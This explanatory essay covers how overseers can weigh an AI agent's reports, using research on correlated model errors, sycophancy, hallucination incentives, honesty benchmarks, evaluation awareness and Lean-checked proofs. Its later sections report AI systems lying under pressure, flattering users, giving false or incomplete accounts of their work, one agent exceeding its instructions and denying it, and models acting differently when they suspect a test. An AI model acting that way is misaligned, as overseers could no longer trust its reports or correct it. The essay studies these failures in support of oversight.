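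*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports newer results that point the same way. On average, the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4 percent of questions, but there was no way to tell which one from the votes.

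Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out how many independent votes a panel of models is worth. Nine models from seven families judged whether one statement followed from another, on 1,000 items. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. A standard formula from survey sampling then gives:

effective votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

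Adding more models with the same average correlation would not raise the figure above about 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with roughly 0.02 percent if their errors had been independent. In each of the three pairs with the most similar errors, the two models came from different companies.

Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. Many of the items are ambiguous, so some of those answers are defensible. But the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes on items where at least 80 percent of the annotators agreed.

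*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an even higher correlation, 0.77, among the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro in forecasts on 568 questions with known outcomes. That figure overstates the problem because Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome. When an event happens, every forecast short of certainty is too low, and when it doesn't, every forecast above zero is too high. Even forecasters with nothing else in common would therefore show correlated errors.

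Correlation is also only part of what an overseer needs to know. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact formula for how often two checkers both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation r, then:

both accept = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

The p₁p₂ term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the rest comes from correlation. For two checkers that each pass 40 percent of bad repairs, the formula gives 0.16 + 0.24r. In the example, the checker with shared blind spots passes 85 percent of the bad repairs that the agent passes, so both pass 34 percent of all bad repairs (0.40 × 0.85). That makes r 0.75, a stronger correlation than in Kohli's typical pair. If the errors of the agent and an equally good checker had a correlation of 0.39, on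 both good and bad repairs, two reports of "fine" would raise the engineer's belief to about 0.936, roughly midway between 0.916 and 0.958.

The formula also explains a disappointing result about pairing models from different companies. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models, whose internals anyone can inspect, partly by training simple classifiers to read truth from the models' internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and with another type of classifier that share rose slightly. If the second checker is less accurate, the p₁p₂ term grows, which can cancel the benefit of the lower correlation.

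For the models' own answers, 8 to 37 percent of the claims that both models in a typical pair accepted were false, depending on which of three datasets the claims came from. Half the claims in those tests were false by design, so the share would be lower for an overseer whose sources are mostly right.

### Looking for errors instead of voting

Shared mistakes do less damage when reviewers are looking for errors than when models vote on an answer. Only one reviewer needs to find an error, because that reviewer can point to it and someone else can check. In a vote, a model that alone has the right answer is outvoted.

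In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested whether general-purpose models and two commercial reviewing tools could find them. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together, the general-purpose models caught 91, and adding the commercial tools raised the total to 93. Refine.ink, a commercial tool, ranked sixth on its own but caught more of the errors GPT-5.5 missed than any other system did. It cost about $8.77 per error caught, compared with a few cents for the leading models.

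All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statements that the authors had registered their plans in advance and reported every measure. A careful reader might have asked about unreported measures, but no system did. Claim 5 is vulnerable in the same way, because if it is false, the most likely reason is a component that nobody opened. A second model that reads the same list of changes is no more likely to notice the missing component than the agent was.

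Litvak didn't measure false positives, meaning reported errors that aren't errors. The eleven systems in the results made 3,641 comments in total, counting duplicates, or more than 360 per paper. Some must concern real flaws the papers already had. Still, pooling reviewers gives someone a much longer list to check, and nobody knows how much of it would be worth the time. A model also decided which comments matched which planted errors, and Litvak only spot-checked the matches.

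It is less clear whether the second reviewer needs to be a different model. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude had written. Two reviews by the same model, each in a fresh session, caught 42.7 percent of the errors. One such review plus one by GPT-5.4 caught 56.7 percent. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, and the difference was not statistically significant. The gain may have come from adding a better reviewer rather than a different one. These percentages are also near the top of the range from Song's repeated runs, and Song could not check the same-model reviews against the model's original output.

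### Choosing a second source for claim 5

Asking the same agent again is the weakest choice. Repeating a question measures consistency, and a model that misread a configuration file will probably misread it the same way the next time. Litvak ran the general-purpose models on each paper three times and found no additional errors. Rewording the prompt or making the answers more random left Kohli's panel worth about the same number of votes, and it was worth slightly fewer when the models reasoned step by step. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) compared models' answers to the same questions in English and another language. The two answers agreed in 11,401 cases, including 225 wrong answers that no consistency check could have found.

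Consistency is still useful evidence, since the other 98 percent of those matching answers were right. A changed answer is also useful, because at least one of two contradictory answers must be false. Gorbett and colleagues use this by putting a claim and its opposite to each model separately. If a model accepts both that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater, an overseer can tell without an answer key that it has made a mistake. If two models both accept both statements, they share a mistake. The method misses cases in which both models accept only the false statement, because these look the same as agreement on the truth.

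A model from another company, with different training, is a better choice than the same agent, but the research above gives little reason to expect much from that alone. Giving the second model different evidence probably helps more. If the engineer shows it the agent's summary, both models will rely on the agent's judgment about which files matter. The engineer should give the second model the changes and access to the company's other code, but not the agent's conclusion.

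Using a different method is better still. The engineer could run the other components' own tests against the repaired software, or use a search tool to list every program that calls the code the agent changed. These methods fail for different reasons than a language model does, but they still have gaps. If the billing component reads the same order records straight from the database, for example, the search won't list it.

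The person who maintains the billing component might remember that. Human and model errors also tend to overlap less than two models' errors do. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.41 between human and model errors and 0.60 between two models' errors. The engineer should question the maintainer before sharing the agent's report, since a person who has read "no other component is affected" is no longer a separate source.

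On the Admiralty Code's scale, a second model's agreement would move claim 5 from a 6 to a 2 at best, because the second model may not be independent of the first.

The engineer could measure the overlap by planting faults that break another component, keeping the ones the agent passes as fine, and counting how many the second checker also passes. If it passed 17 of 20, the rate would be 85 percent, as in the example, but with so few faults the true rate could be anywhere between about 62 and 97 percent. The engineer would also need to include some good repairs to see how often the checker raises false alarms. Planted faults may not resemble natural ones, as Litvak also admits.

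### If full independence is unattainable

Someone could object that no two sources are fully independent. Software engineers debated this decades ago over N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program and a vote among the versions decides each output. The method seemed to require that the versions fail independently. Theorists replied that teams working from the same specification would misinterpret the same ambiguities, and a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 programmers found far more shared failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently.

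In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated that experiment with AI agents. They gave agents running models from several companies the original specification, which describes a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed a screening test and were then run on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 of those inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many programs contained the same geometric mistake, using the circle that passes through three points when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them.

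Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a group of three. These averages overstate the benefit, because one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the single programs' failures, and any two sound partners could outvote it. Voting could not fix the shared mistake, and the worst groups of three failed on 419 inputs. So partly independent sources protected well against errors that only one source made, but hardly at all against errors they shared.

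The objection is right that overseers will rarely get full independence, but Bayes' rule doesn't require it. Sources have to err independently only if the overseer multiplies their separate likelihood ratios. The calculation for the checker with shared blind spots was just as valid because it used a ratio that already accounted for the agent's report. Requiring both sources to agree can't let through more bad repairs than the better of the two would alone, however closely their errors match, but it can hold up more good ones, as the table shows.

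Often the engineer won't know how much the checker's errors overlap with the agent's. If a checker as good as the agent agrees with it, the probability is between 0.905, if the agreement adds nothing, and 0.958, if the checker is fully independent. If the company would release the repair at 0.905, or would hold it back even at 0.958, the engineer doesn't need to know how independent the checker is. If the company's threshold for release is between those two figures, running the billing component's tests is probably a better use of time than asking a third model.

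## Allowing for a source's incentives and its awareness of being tested

The agent also repeats claim 4 about its new repair, that it changed nothing outside the project. The company has checked 25 earlier claims of this kind, and all of them were true. But this is also what an engineer hopes to read, and developers train agents partly on what people like to read. Courts, medical journals and intelligence agencies often deal with sources who gain from being believed. They usually keep listening to these sources but trust some of their claims less than others.

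### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson can sensibly choose between two experts who contradict each other. The layperson might have five kinds of evidence:

1. the arguments the experts give for their own views and against each other's
2. how many other experts agree with each of them
3. what people who can judge expertise think of them, including the credentials they have earned
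4. their interests and biases
5. their track records

The Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy* offers policy makers much the same list as a set of questions.

A layperson can rarely judge an expert's arguments directly, because the premises are often as technical as the conclusion. Goldman suggests watching how experts debate each other. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more. But he warns that quick, smooth replies are a poor sign of knowledge, since a practised debater or a coached witness can produce them. A language model can also produce such replies on any subject.

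Counting how many experts agree can also mislead. Goldman uses Bayesian reasoning to show that a disciple who would agree with his guru whether or not the guru was right adds no evidence to the guru's word. The same reasoning applies to two models with shared blind spots.

In discussing a source's interests, Goldman cites a 1999 study by Mark Friedberg and colleagues of published research on new cancer drugs. Of the studies with nonprofit funding, 38 percent reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those with drug-company funding. Company-funded researchers may have bent their results, or companies may mainly fund studies of drugs they already expect to do well. A reader who can't tell which happened has reason to take a favourable company-funded study less seriously and an unfavourable one more seriously.

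Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of all. Laypeople can check an expert's past answers because many claims are hard to judge when the expert makes them but easy to judge later. Few people can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but anyone standing in the right place on the day can see whether it happens. The same is true of claim 1, that the agent fixed the fault, because the company will notice if orders keep disappearing. Claim 4 is different because a stray change to another project could go unnoticed for months. The agent's record on claims of this kind will therefore grow only if someone checks them.

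*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues for giving up on Goldman's problem. Overseers are at least better placed than his layperson, because they can sometimes check the claim itself.

### Why costless claims tell a listener less

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much an interested party can convey through cheap talk, which economists define as claims that the speaker can make without effort or penalty and that the listener can't check.

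Suppose a contractor knows how many days a job needs, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. The client wants to allow exactly that many days, but the contractor wants 10 more. Each side's loss grows with the square of the difference between the days allowed and the days it wanted.

The client can't believe exact figures, because the contractor would then add ten days to each. But the client can believe a contractor who says only "short" or "long", and allow 15 days for a short job and 65 for a long one. A contractor whose job needs 20 days wants 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so he has no reason to lie and says "short". The dividing line is a job that needs 30 days, for which he wants 40, halfway between 15 and 65. Jobs below that line average 15 days and jobs above it average 65, so the client is also right to allow those times.

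At most two different messages can work here. Three could work if the contractor wanted only 5 extra days, but if he wanted 25 or more, the client would learn nothing from him. In general, cheap talk can convey less when the two sides' interests are further apart.

A statement is more credible when making it harms the speaker's own interests. American courts usually exclude hearsay, but Rule 804 of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes an exception for statements against interest. If the speaker is unavailable to testify, the court may admit a statement so damaging to them, such as an admission of debt, that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it was true. Someone might still confess to a crime to protect a relative, so in criminal cases the rule also requires supporting circumstances when a statement exposes the speaker to prosecution. The harm to the speaker is evidence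 only of sincerity, because people can honestly admit to debts they don't owe.

Intelligence agencies look into a human source's motives as part of *asset validation*. Officers try to establish the source's identity, whether they could have seen what they report, what they want in return, and whether another service controls them. Curveball wanted asylum in Germany, and in 2011 he told the Guardian that he had lied to help bring down Saddam Hussein. Knowing his motives would have been a good reason not to rely on the parts of his story that nobody could confirm, but it would not have shown that the story was false, because honest defectors often want the same things.

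### How training can act like an interest

A language model's developer repeatedly adjusts it towards outputs that score well. If raters or automatic graders prefer a certain kind of statement, the model will tend to make more such statements, true or not. For the listener, the effect can be much the same as if the model had a stake in the answer, even though it has no salary and may not want anything. The comparison with the contractor is loose, because he works out what the client will believe, whereas training can slant a model's statements without any such calculation.

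The best-known slant is *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found it in all five AI assistants they tested, and found that human raters sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users too much. The company later said a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

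Overseers can reduce the problem by not revealing which answer they want. "You didn't touch anything outside the project, did you?" invites a no, and an angry accusation might produce an equally unreliable yes. "Which files did you create, change or delete?" has no obviously pleasing answer.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

Automatic scoring can also create a slant, even without a human to please. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models to students who guess in exams because a blank scores nothing. Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model with even a 5 percent chance of being right gets a better score on average by answering. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including SWE-bench, which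 tests whether models can fix faults in software.

Their remedy is to take away points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. With a penalty of *L* points, answering earns on average:

expected score = p − L × (1 − p)

The table shows the expected score for answering, which is above zero only if *p* is greater than L / (1 + L). Abstaining always earns zero.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
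|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Guessing always raises a model's expected score if wrong answers carry no penalty, but with a penalty of 3 points, it does so only if the model is more than 75 percent likely to be right.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) showed how ordinary accuracy scoring can favour a worse source. They compared two OpenAI models on 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, although it got more than three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

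They also tried a simple fix on four leading models. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if its two answers differed. This lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49 to 42 percent, which would look worse on most leaderboards, but it raised the model's average score from 0.05 to 0.28 when one point was deducted for each error.

This shows the direction of the scoring incentive, but not its strength. A developer can penalise errors in training even if public benchmarks don't. Still, developers use benchmark scores to choose between models and training methods, so the incentive probably has some effect.

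Stating the penalty doesn't solve the problem by itself. The four leading models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 they all scored below zero, which is worse than if they had never answered. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, told 12 versions of small open models to answer only if they were more than 75 percent likely to be right. Adding a line that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20 to 91 percent. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 percent changed the rate by less than one percentage point. The models seem to have responded more to being offered the phrase than to their chances of being right.

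Moon's main models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better. But an engineer who tells an agent to mention any doubts should check whether the doubts it mentions are about the claims that turn out to be false.

### Telling a lie from a mistake

A wrong guess isn't necessarily a lie. Elizabeth Fricker's conditions of sincerity and competence separate the two in theory. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, do so in practice by comparing what a model states under pressure with what it states without any:

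1. They ask the model about a fact several times in a neutral way. If its answers agree, they count as its belief.
2. They give it a task that creates a reason to state something else, such as writing a press statement for someone whom the truth would embarrass.
3. They compare the results. If the statement contradicts the belief, the model has lied. If the belief contradicts the facts, the model is mistaken.

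A model that sincerely repeats a falsehood counts as honest but inaccurate. Lie rates published in March 2025 ranged from 26.6 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 percent for Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate but no more honest.

Newer models do much better. *Honesty & Hallucinations* summarises figures from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which had an honesty rate of 95.4 percent on MASK, compared with 90.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But Anthropic found its later Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often followed some developers' instructions to assert claims it knew to be false.

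Small differences between these scores may not mean much, because when Ren and colleagues labelled 150 cases by hand, their automated scoring matched the labels only 86.4 percent of the time. MASK doesn't count evasive answers as lies or test whether a model leaves out something important, so an agent could get an excellent score and still write misleading reports about its own work.

### False and incomplete reports of work

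Results on reports of this kind vary widely. Digital Applied (2026), a blog post about another Anthropic system card, reports that the rate of dishonest summaries in a test of coding work was 4.6 percent for Claude Fable 5 and 65.2 percent for Sonnet 4.6. On MASK, Sonnet 4.6 had an honesty rate of 89.1 percent. The tests differ in many ways, and the blog post is a weak source, but an overseer who used the MASK score to judge Sonnet 4.6's work reports could have been badly misled.

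Real incidents have also involved false reports. In October 2026, according to ABC News, OpenAI described an agent that had gone beyond what its instructions allowed and then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation. In November, the company reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that its new models did about as well as their predecessor on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Adding instructions to OpenAI's coding tool substantially reduced these omissions.

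An omission can be harder to catch than a false denial because it leaves the overseer with no statement to check. The engineer can get a statement by asking what the agent was unable to do. If the agent answers "nothing" but the log shows that it couldn't open a file, the engineer can add the false claim to the agent's track record.

Overseers should ask an agent about facts rather than whether it behaved well. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, asked models about their own attempts to cheat in tests. The models didn't consistently admit to these attempts, and they described them as wrong less than half the time. Even when they admitted to cheating, they often described it as allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. An agent that is mistaken about where the project ends could honestly answer no to "Did you go outside the project?", but a list of the files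 it changed would show the mistake.

### When the model suspects a test

In 2015 American regulators accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. The cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on the road. The test results were accurate measurements of the cars' emissions during tests, but not of their emissions in normal driving.

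*Evaluation awareness* is a model's judgment, correct or not, that it is being tested. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, a track record based on tests will overstate its reliability in ordinary use. This can happen without any plan to deceive, since training may have taught the model to be careful in situations that look like tests.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) states that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. In December 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic said that Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion of being tested than other recent Claude models did, which makes its real-world behaviour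 harder to predict.

Suppose a company tests such a model 300 times and finds no false claims, but the model said in 96 percent of the tests that it might be being tested. That leaves only 12 tests in which it didn't say so, and 12 correct results are compatible with an error rate as high as 22 percent. Even in those 12, the model may have recognised the test without mentioning it.

The other 288 results still have some value. A model that suspects a test may behave as it would have anyway. If it suspects tests just as often in ordinary work, its test results may still reflect how it behaves there. The record is misleading only if suspicion changes the model's behaviour and is more common in tests than in use. An overseer therefore needs results from ordinary work to compare with the test results.

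For claim 4, suppose that 20 of the 25 checked claims came from trial runs before the company adopted the agent, and only five from real repairs. All 25 are compatible with an error rate of up to 11 percent, but the five from real repairs with one of up to 45 percent. The engineer should record the trial and repair counts separately beside the source grade.

### Rewarding admissions

A report that the agent did change something outside the project would deserve more weight than claim 4, since it is closer to a statement against interest. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agent makes such a change in 100 of every 1,000 repairs and admits it in 30 of those. It also wrongly reports a change in 9 of the other 900. Of its 39 reports of a change, 30 are true, so such a report raises the probability of an outside change from 10 to about 77 percent. Its denials are wrong in 70 of 961 cases,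 so a denial lowers the probability only from 10 to about 7 percent.

A developer could train the agent to admit more, but this could make each admission less informative. If the agent were rewarded for any admission, it might admit 60 of the 100 real changes and also report 90 that never happened. Only 40 percent of its admissions would then be true. Its denials would be slightly more reliable, with about 5 percent false. Whether this is an improvement depends on how long it takes to check a false alarm and how much damage a missed change would do.

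It is better to reward *accurate* admissions, as OpenAI tried to do in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025). After answering, a version of GPT-5 wrote a separate "confession" about how well it had followed its instructions. A judge scored the confession only for honesty, and that score did not affect the reward for the answer, so the model lost no reward by admitting that its answer was bad. When it had lied or left out shortcomings in the answer, it often admitted this in the confession, and training made the confessions modestly more honest.

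This is a promising way to weaken the incentive to hide problems, but if the judge can't tell that a confession is false, training may reward a convincing cover story. A model also can't confess to a mistake it didn't notice. If a script the agent ran changed a shared file without the agent knowing, even a perfectly honest agent would make claim 4.

### Checks the agent cannot predict

Researchers at West Virginia University uncovered the Volkswagen problem by measuring emissions on the road. The engineer can similarly choose completed repairs at random, after the agent has reported on them, and compare its reports with what it did. The agent then can't behave well only on the repairs somebody will check. It may still have learned that this company checks its work, but that does no harm if it makes the agent more careful everywhere.

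Checking real work afterwards also avoids the difficulty of building a realistic test. The main drawback is that any damage is done before the check finds it. For irreversible actions, such as deleting customer records, the company still needs trial runs and limits on what the agent can do. Random checks may also miss rare faults.

For the new repair, the engineer asks the agent to list every file it created, changed or deleted, anywhere, and anything it couldn't do. If the list includes a shared settings file, the engineer should look there first, because that admission is probably true. If the list contains only project files, the invented figures still give about a 7 percent chance that the agent changed something elsewhere. Asking again wouldn't lower that chance much, so the engineer needs a record that the agent didn't write.

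## Asking for evidence that can be checked without trusting the source

Claim 4, that the agent changed nothing outside the project, can have such a record. Before the repair starts, separate software computes a fingerprint, a short code that changes if the file does, for every file the agent could reach. It does the same after the repair. If the fingerprints of the files outside the project match, the agent left those files as it found them, whatever its track record or incentives. The engineer still has to trust the fingerprinting software and make sure it covers every place the agent could write to.

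Scientists have wanted evidence they can check without trusting the source for centuries. The Royal Society of London, founded in 1660, took the motto *Nullius in verba*, roughly "take nobody's word for it". A paper's methods section is supposed to let a stranger repeat the work, and many journals now also ask authors to share their data and code.

With the data and code, a reader can *reproduce* a result by rerunning the same analysis, or test its *robustness* by trying other reasonable analyses. *Replicating* it means testing the claim on evidence the original analysis didn't use. Reproduction catches calculation errors, but if the data were bad, it will give the same wrong answer.

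### How often findings replicate

In the best-known replication project, published in 2015, Brian Nosek and colleagues repeated 100 psychology studies. Ninety-seven percent of the original studies had reported statistically significant results, but only 36 percent of the repeats did. The New York Times (2026) gives the success rate as 39 percent, a figure based on the replicating teams' own judgement. In a later project on cancer biology, fewer than half of 50 experiments held up.

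The largest recent effort is SCORE, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), 865 researchers took part. In SCORE's replication study, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner and colleagues (2026) randomly selected papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals. They tested 274 positive findings from 164 of those papers. Other researchers reviewed each plan in advance. The samples were large enough to give a typical replication a better than 99 percent chance of detecting an effect as big as the original.

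About half of the findings replicated, 55.1 percent counted by claim or 49.3 percent if each paper counts once. For almost 10 percent of the papers, the replication found a significant result that conflicted with the original pattern. The median correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10, so the typical effect explained about 1 percent of the variation in the data, down from about 6 percent.

The "about half" figure depends on what counts as success. Tyner and colleagues tried 13 measures and got rates from 28.6 to 74.8 percent. The highest rate came from pooling the new data with the original data, a method that partly counts the original study as support for itself.

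A failed replication doesn't prove the original study wrong. Suppose a 2009 study of political behaviour used President Obama as its example. A team repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country, and each choice tests a slightly different claim.

Even so, these results are a reason to keep checking a claim after tracing it to a real paper. An AI system can cite a social-science paper accurately and still pass on a finding that has only about an even chance of holding up in a new test.

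### The trust that remains

In *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), Hardwig argued that scientists must trust one another, however good their methods, because they cannot redo all of one another's work. They need their colleagues to be honest, competent and careful, and to know the limits of their own knowledge. For Hardwig, scientific knowledge therefore rests partly on the character of scientists.

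Peer review does not remove this dependence, because referees read a paper but seldom rerun the work. Zeilberger (2026), a computer scientist, gives a mild example. When Google DeepMind translated one of his published papers into a language that a computer can check, the translation revealed a faulty step in the proof of a lemma and an easy fix. He thinks the referees probably missed the error because they correctly believed the lemma was true and read the passage a bit too quickly.

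Readers of SCORE have to trust its researchers too. But the Center for Open Science notes that the team has put its data, materials and code online, so a reader who doubts a particular result can look into it. Few readers will, and the rest rely partly on their checks.

### Cheap to check, expensive to find

Some answers need much less trust because they are far easier to check than to find. Someone looking for two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 could try each prime in turn, and would fail 22 times before reaching 83. Anyone told that the answer is 83 × 97 can confirm it with one multiplication, whether it came from a mathematician, a language model or a lucky guess.

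Checking an answer can take far less work than finding one. In a problem called 3-SAT, the solver gets a list of conditions, each involving three on-off switches, and must find a setting of all the switches that meets every condition. With 50 switches there are about 10¹⁵ settings. A computer trying a million per second would need about 36 years to test them all, but it could check one proposed setting in a fraction of a second.

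This advantage can disappear when the answer is negative. Someone who reports that *no* setting works may have no comparably short evidence to show. Claim 5, that no other component is affected, has the same form. One affected component would refute it, but confirming it means checking every other component.

Before asking an AI system for evidence, then, an overseer should work out what kind of check a claim allows:

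| Check available | Typical claims | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical | A formal proof, a factorisation, a test result | Claims 2 and 4 |
| Costly | The result of an experiment, the absence of side effects | Claims 1, 3 and 5, in very different amounts |
| None at present | A forecast, a motive | Why the agent preferred this method |

Time will settle most forecasts, but it may never settle a motive.

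The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), proposed in 1999, was a conjecture about how hard the finding has to be. It held that there is some fixed number *c* greater than zero such that every method for solving 3-SAT with *n* switches needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case. In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it. Leaving aside a much smaller factor, their method takes at most:

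steps = 2^O(n log log n / √log n)

The O allows for a constant multiple. As *n* grows, this exponent becomes smaller than *cn*, however small *c* is, which ETH ruled out.

In practice, the gap between finding a solution and checking one is as wide as before. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from OpenAI's paper that its algorithm tries every setting of the variables unless the input has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses. No computer could store such an input.

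### What a Lean proof settles

Both companies also wrote their proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program called the kernel checks that every step of a Lean proof follows from what came before. A person can therefore accept a proof without knowing anything about its source, which is about as close as an overseer can get to evidence that needs no trust.

People still have to be careful about what "checked in Lean" covers. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) examines this for OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers in October, about 45 percent of which came with Lean code. OpenAI has since retracted three of the others because of a sign error. The post recommends testing AI-written Lean code before relying on it. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* lists the questions to ask:

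1. Does the formal statement match the claim made in words?
2. Does the file compile?
3. Does the proof use only the stated axioms?
4. Does a second kernel agree?

Software can answer all of these questions except whether the statement matches the claim. Artificial Wasteland checked the 26 Lean files behind its own web pages against them. Six kernels accepted every file, though two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean. The larger problem was that 13 claims in the prose went beyond what the files proved.

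The need for a second kernel became clear in July 2026, when someone published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, and Lean accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the proof exploited a kernel bug, which Lean's developers fixed within an hour of receiving a report that isolated it. The false proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, a separately written kernel, because of an unrelated bug that nanoda's developers had already fixed. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developers had copied that part of the design. So a second checker helps most if it was written independently and is kept up to date.

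A proof can also assume too much. In May 2026 a company reported that its AI system had translated a whole ChatGPT-written paper, a counterexample to a conjecture of Paul Erdős, into Lean. The mathematician whose account appears in *human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* read the translation and found it proved only that the counterexample works if a certain deep theorem of number theory holds. That theorem is well established, but the Lean file didn't prove it.

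### Reading the statement

The two ETH refutations show what reading the formal statement involves. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) and others point out that OpenAI's Lean proof establishes a slightly slower running time than its paper, with (log log *n*)² in place of log log *n*. This weaker bound still refutes ETH. Szeider compared the formal statement with the intended result and found it correct for the weaker bound.

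Anthropic stated in its documents that the match between its Lean file and its paper is not machine-checked. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), AI models made that comparison, and the proof's only reviewers were other copies of the models that wrote it. The lack of independent reviewers hardly matters for the logic, because Lean's kernel checks it anyway. It matters more for the comparison, since copies of a model are likely to misread a definition in the same way. However, Anthropic kept the file with the statement short so that a person could read it.

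Volunteers also found that both Lean proofs counted steps on a theoretical machine, while both papers gave times for an ordinary computer. Carlos Toledo pointed this out on the day of the announcements, and eleven days later he reported checks that closed the gap. According to Toledo's records, whether the Lean definition of ETH is the textbook one "remains a reading, not a theorem".

Reading a theorem's statement is a tiny part of the work of checking a formal proof. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the proof an Anthropic mathematician released in November 2026 has 17.4 million lines of Lean. Nobody could read them all, but an expert can read the twenty-odd lines that state the theorem, though this can take some time. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through them. Some come from a shared library that many people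 have already examined. Others are new, and in two of those, changing a "less than" to "less than or equal to" would make the statement false.

A Lean proof of a theorem doesn't guarantee that the argument printed in the paper is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the company's written proof. A reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can still rely on the Lean proof, provided the formal statement is right. But a mathematician who wants to reuse a step from the written argument can't assume that Lean has checked it.

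### Credit and understanding

A proof assistant's kernel cannot establish whose ideas a proof uses. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result led to a dispute over outside mathematicians' unpublished research, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Settling such questions takes people who know the literature, and sometimes records of who told whom what.

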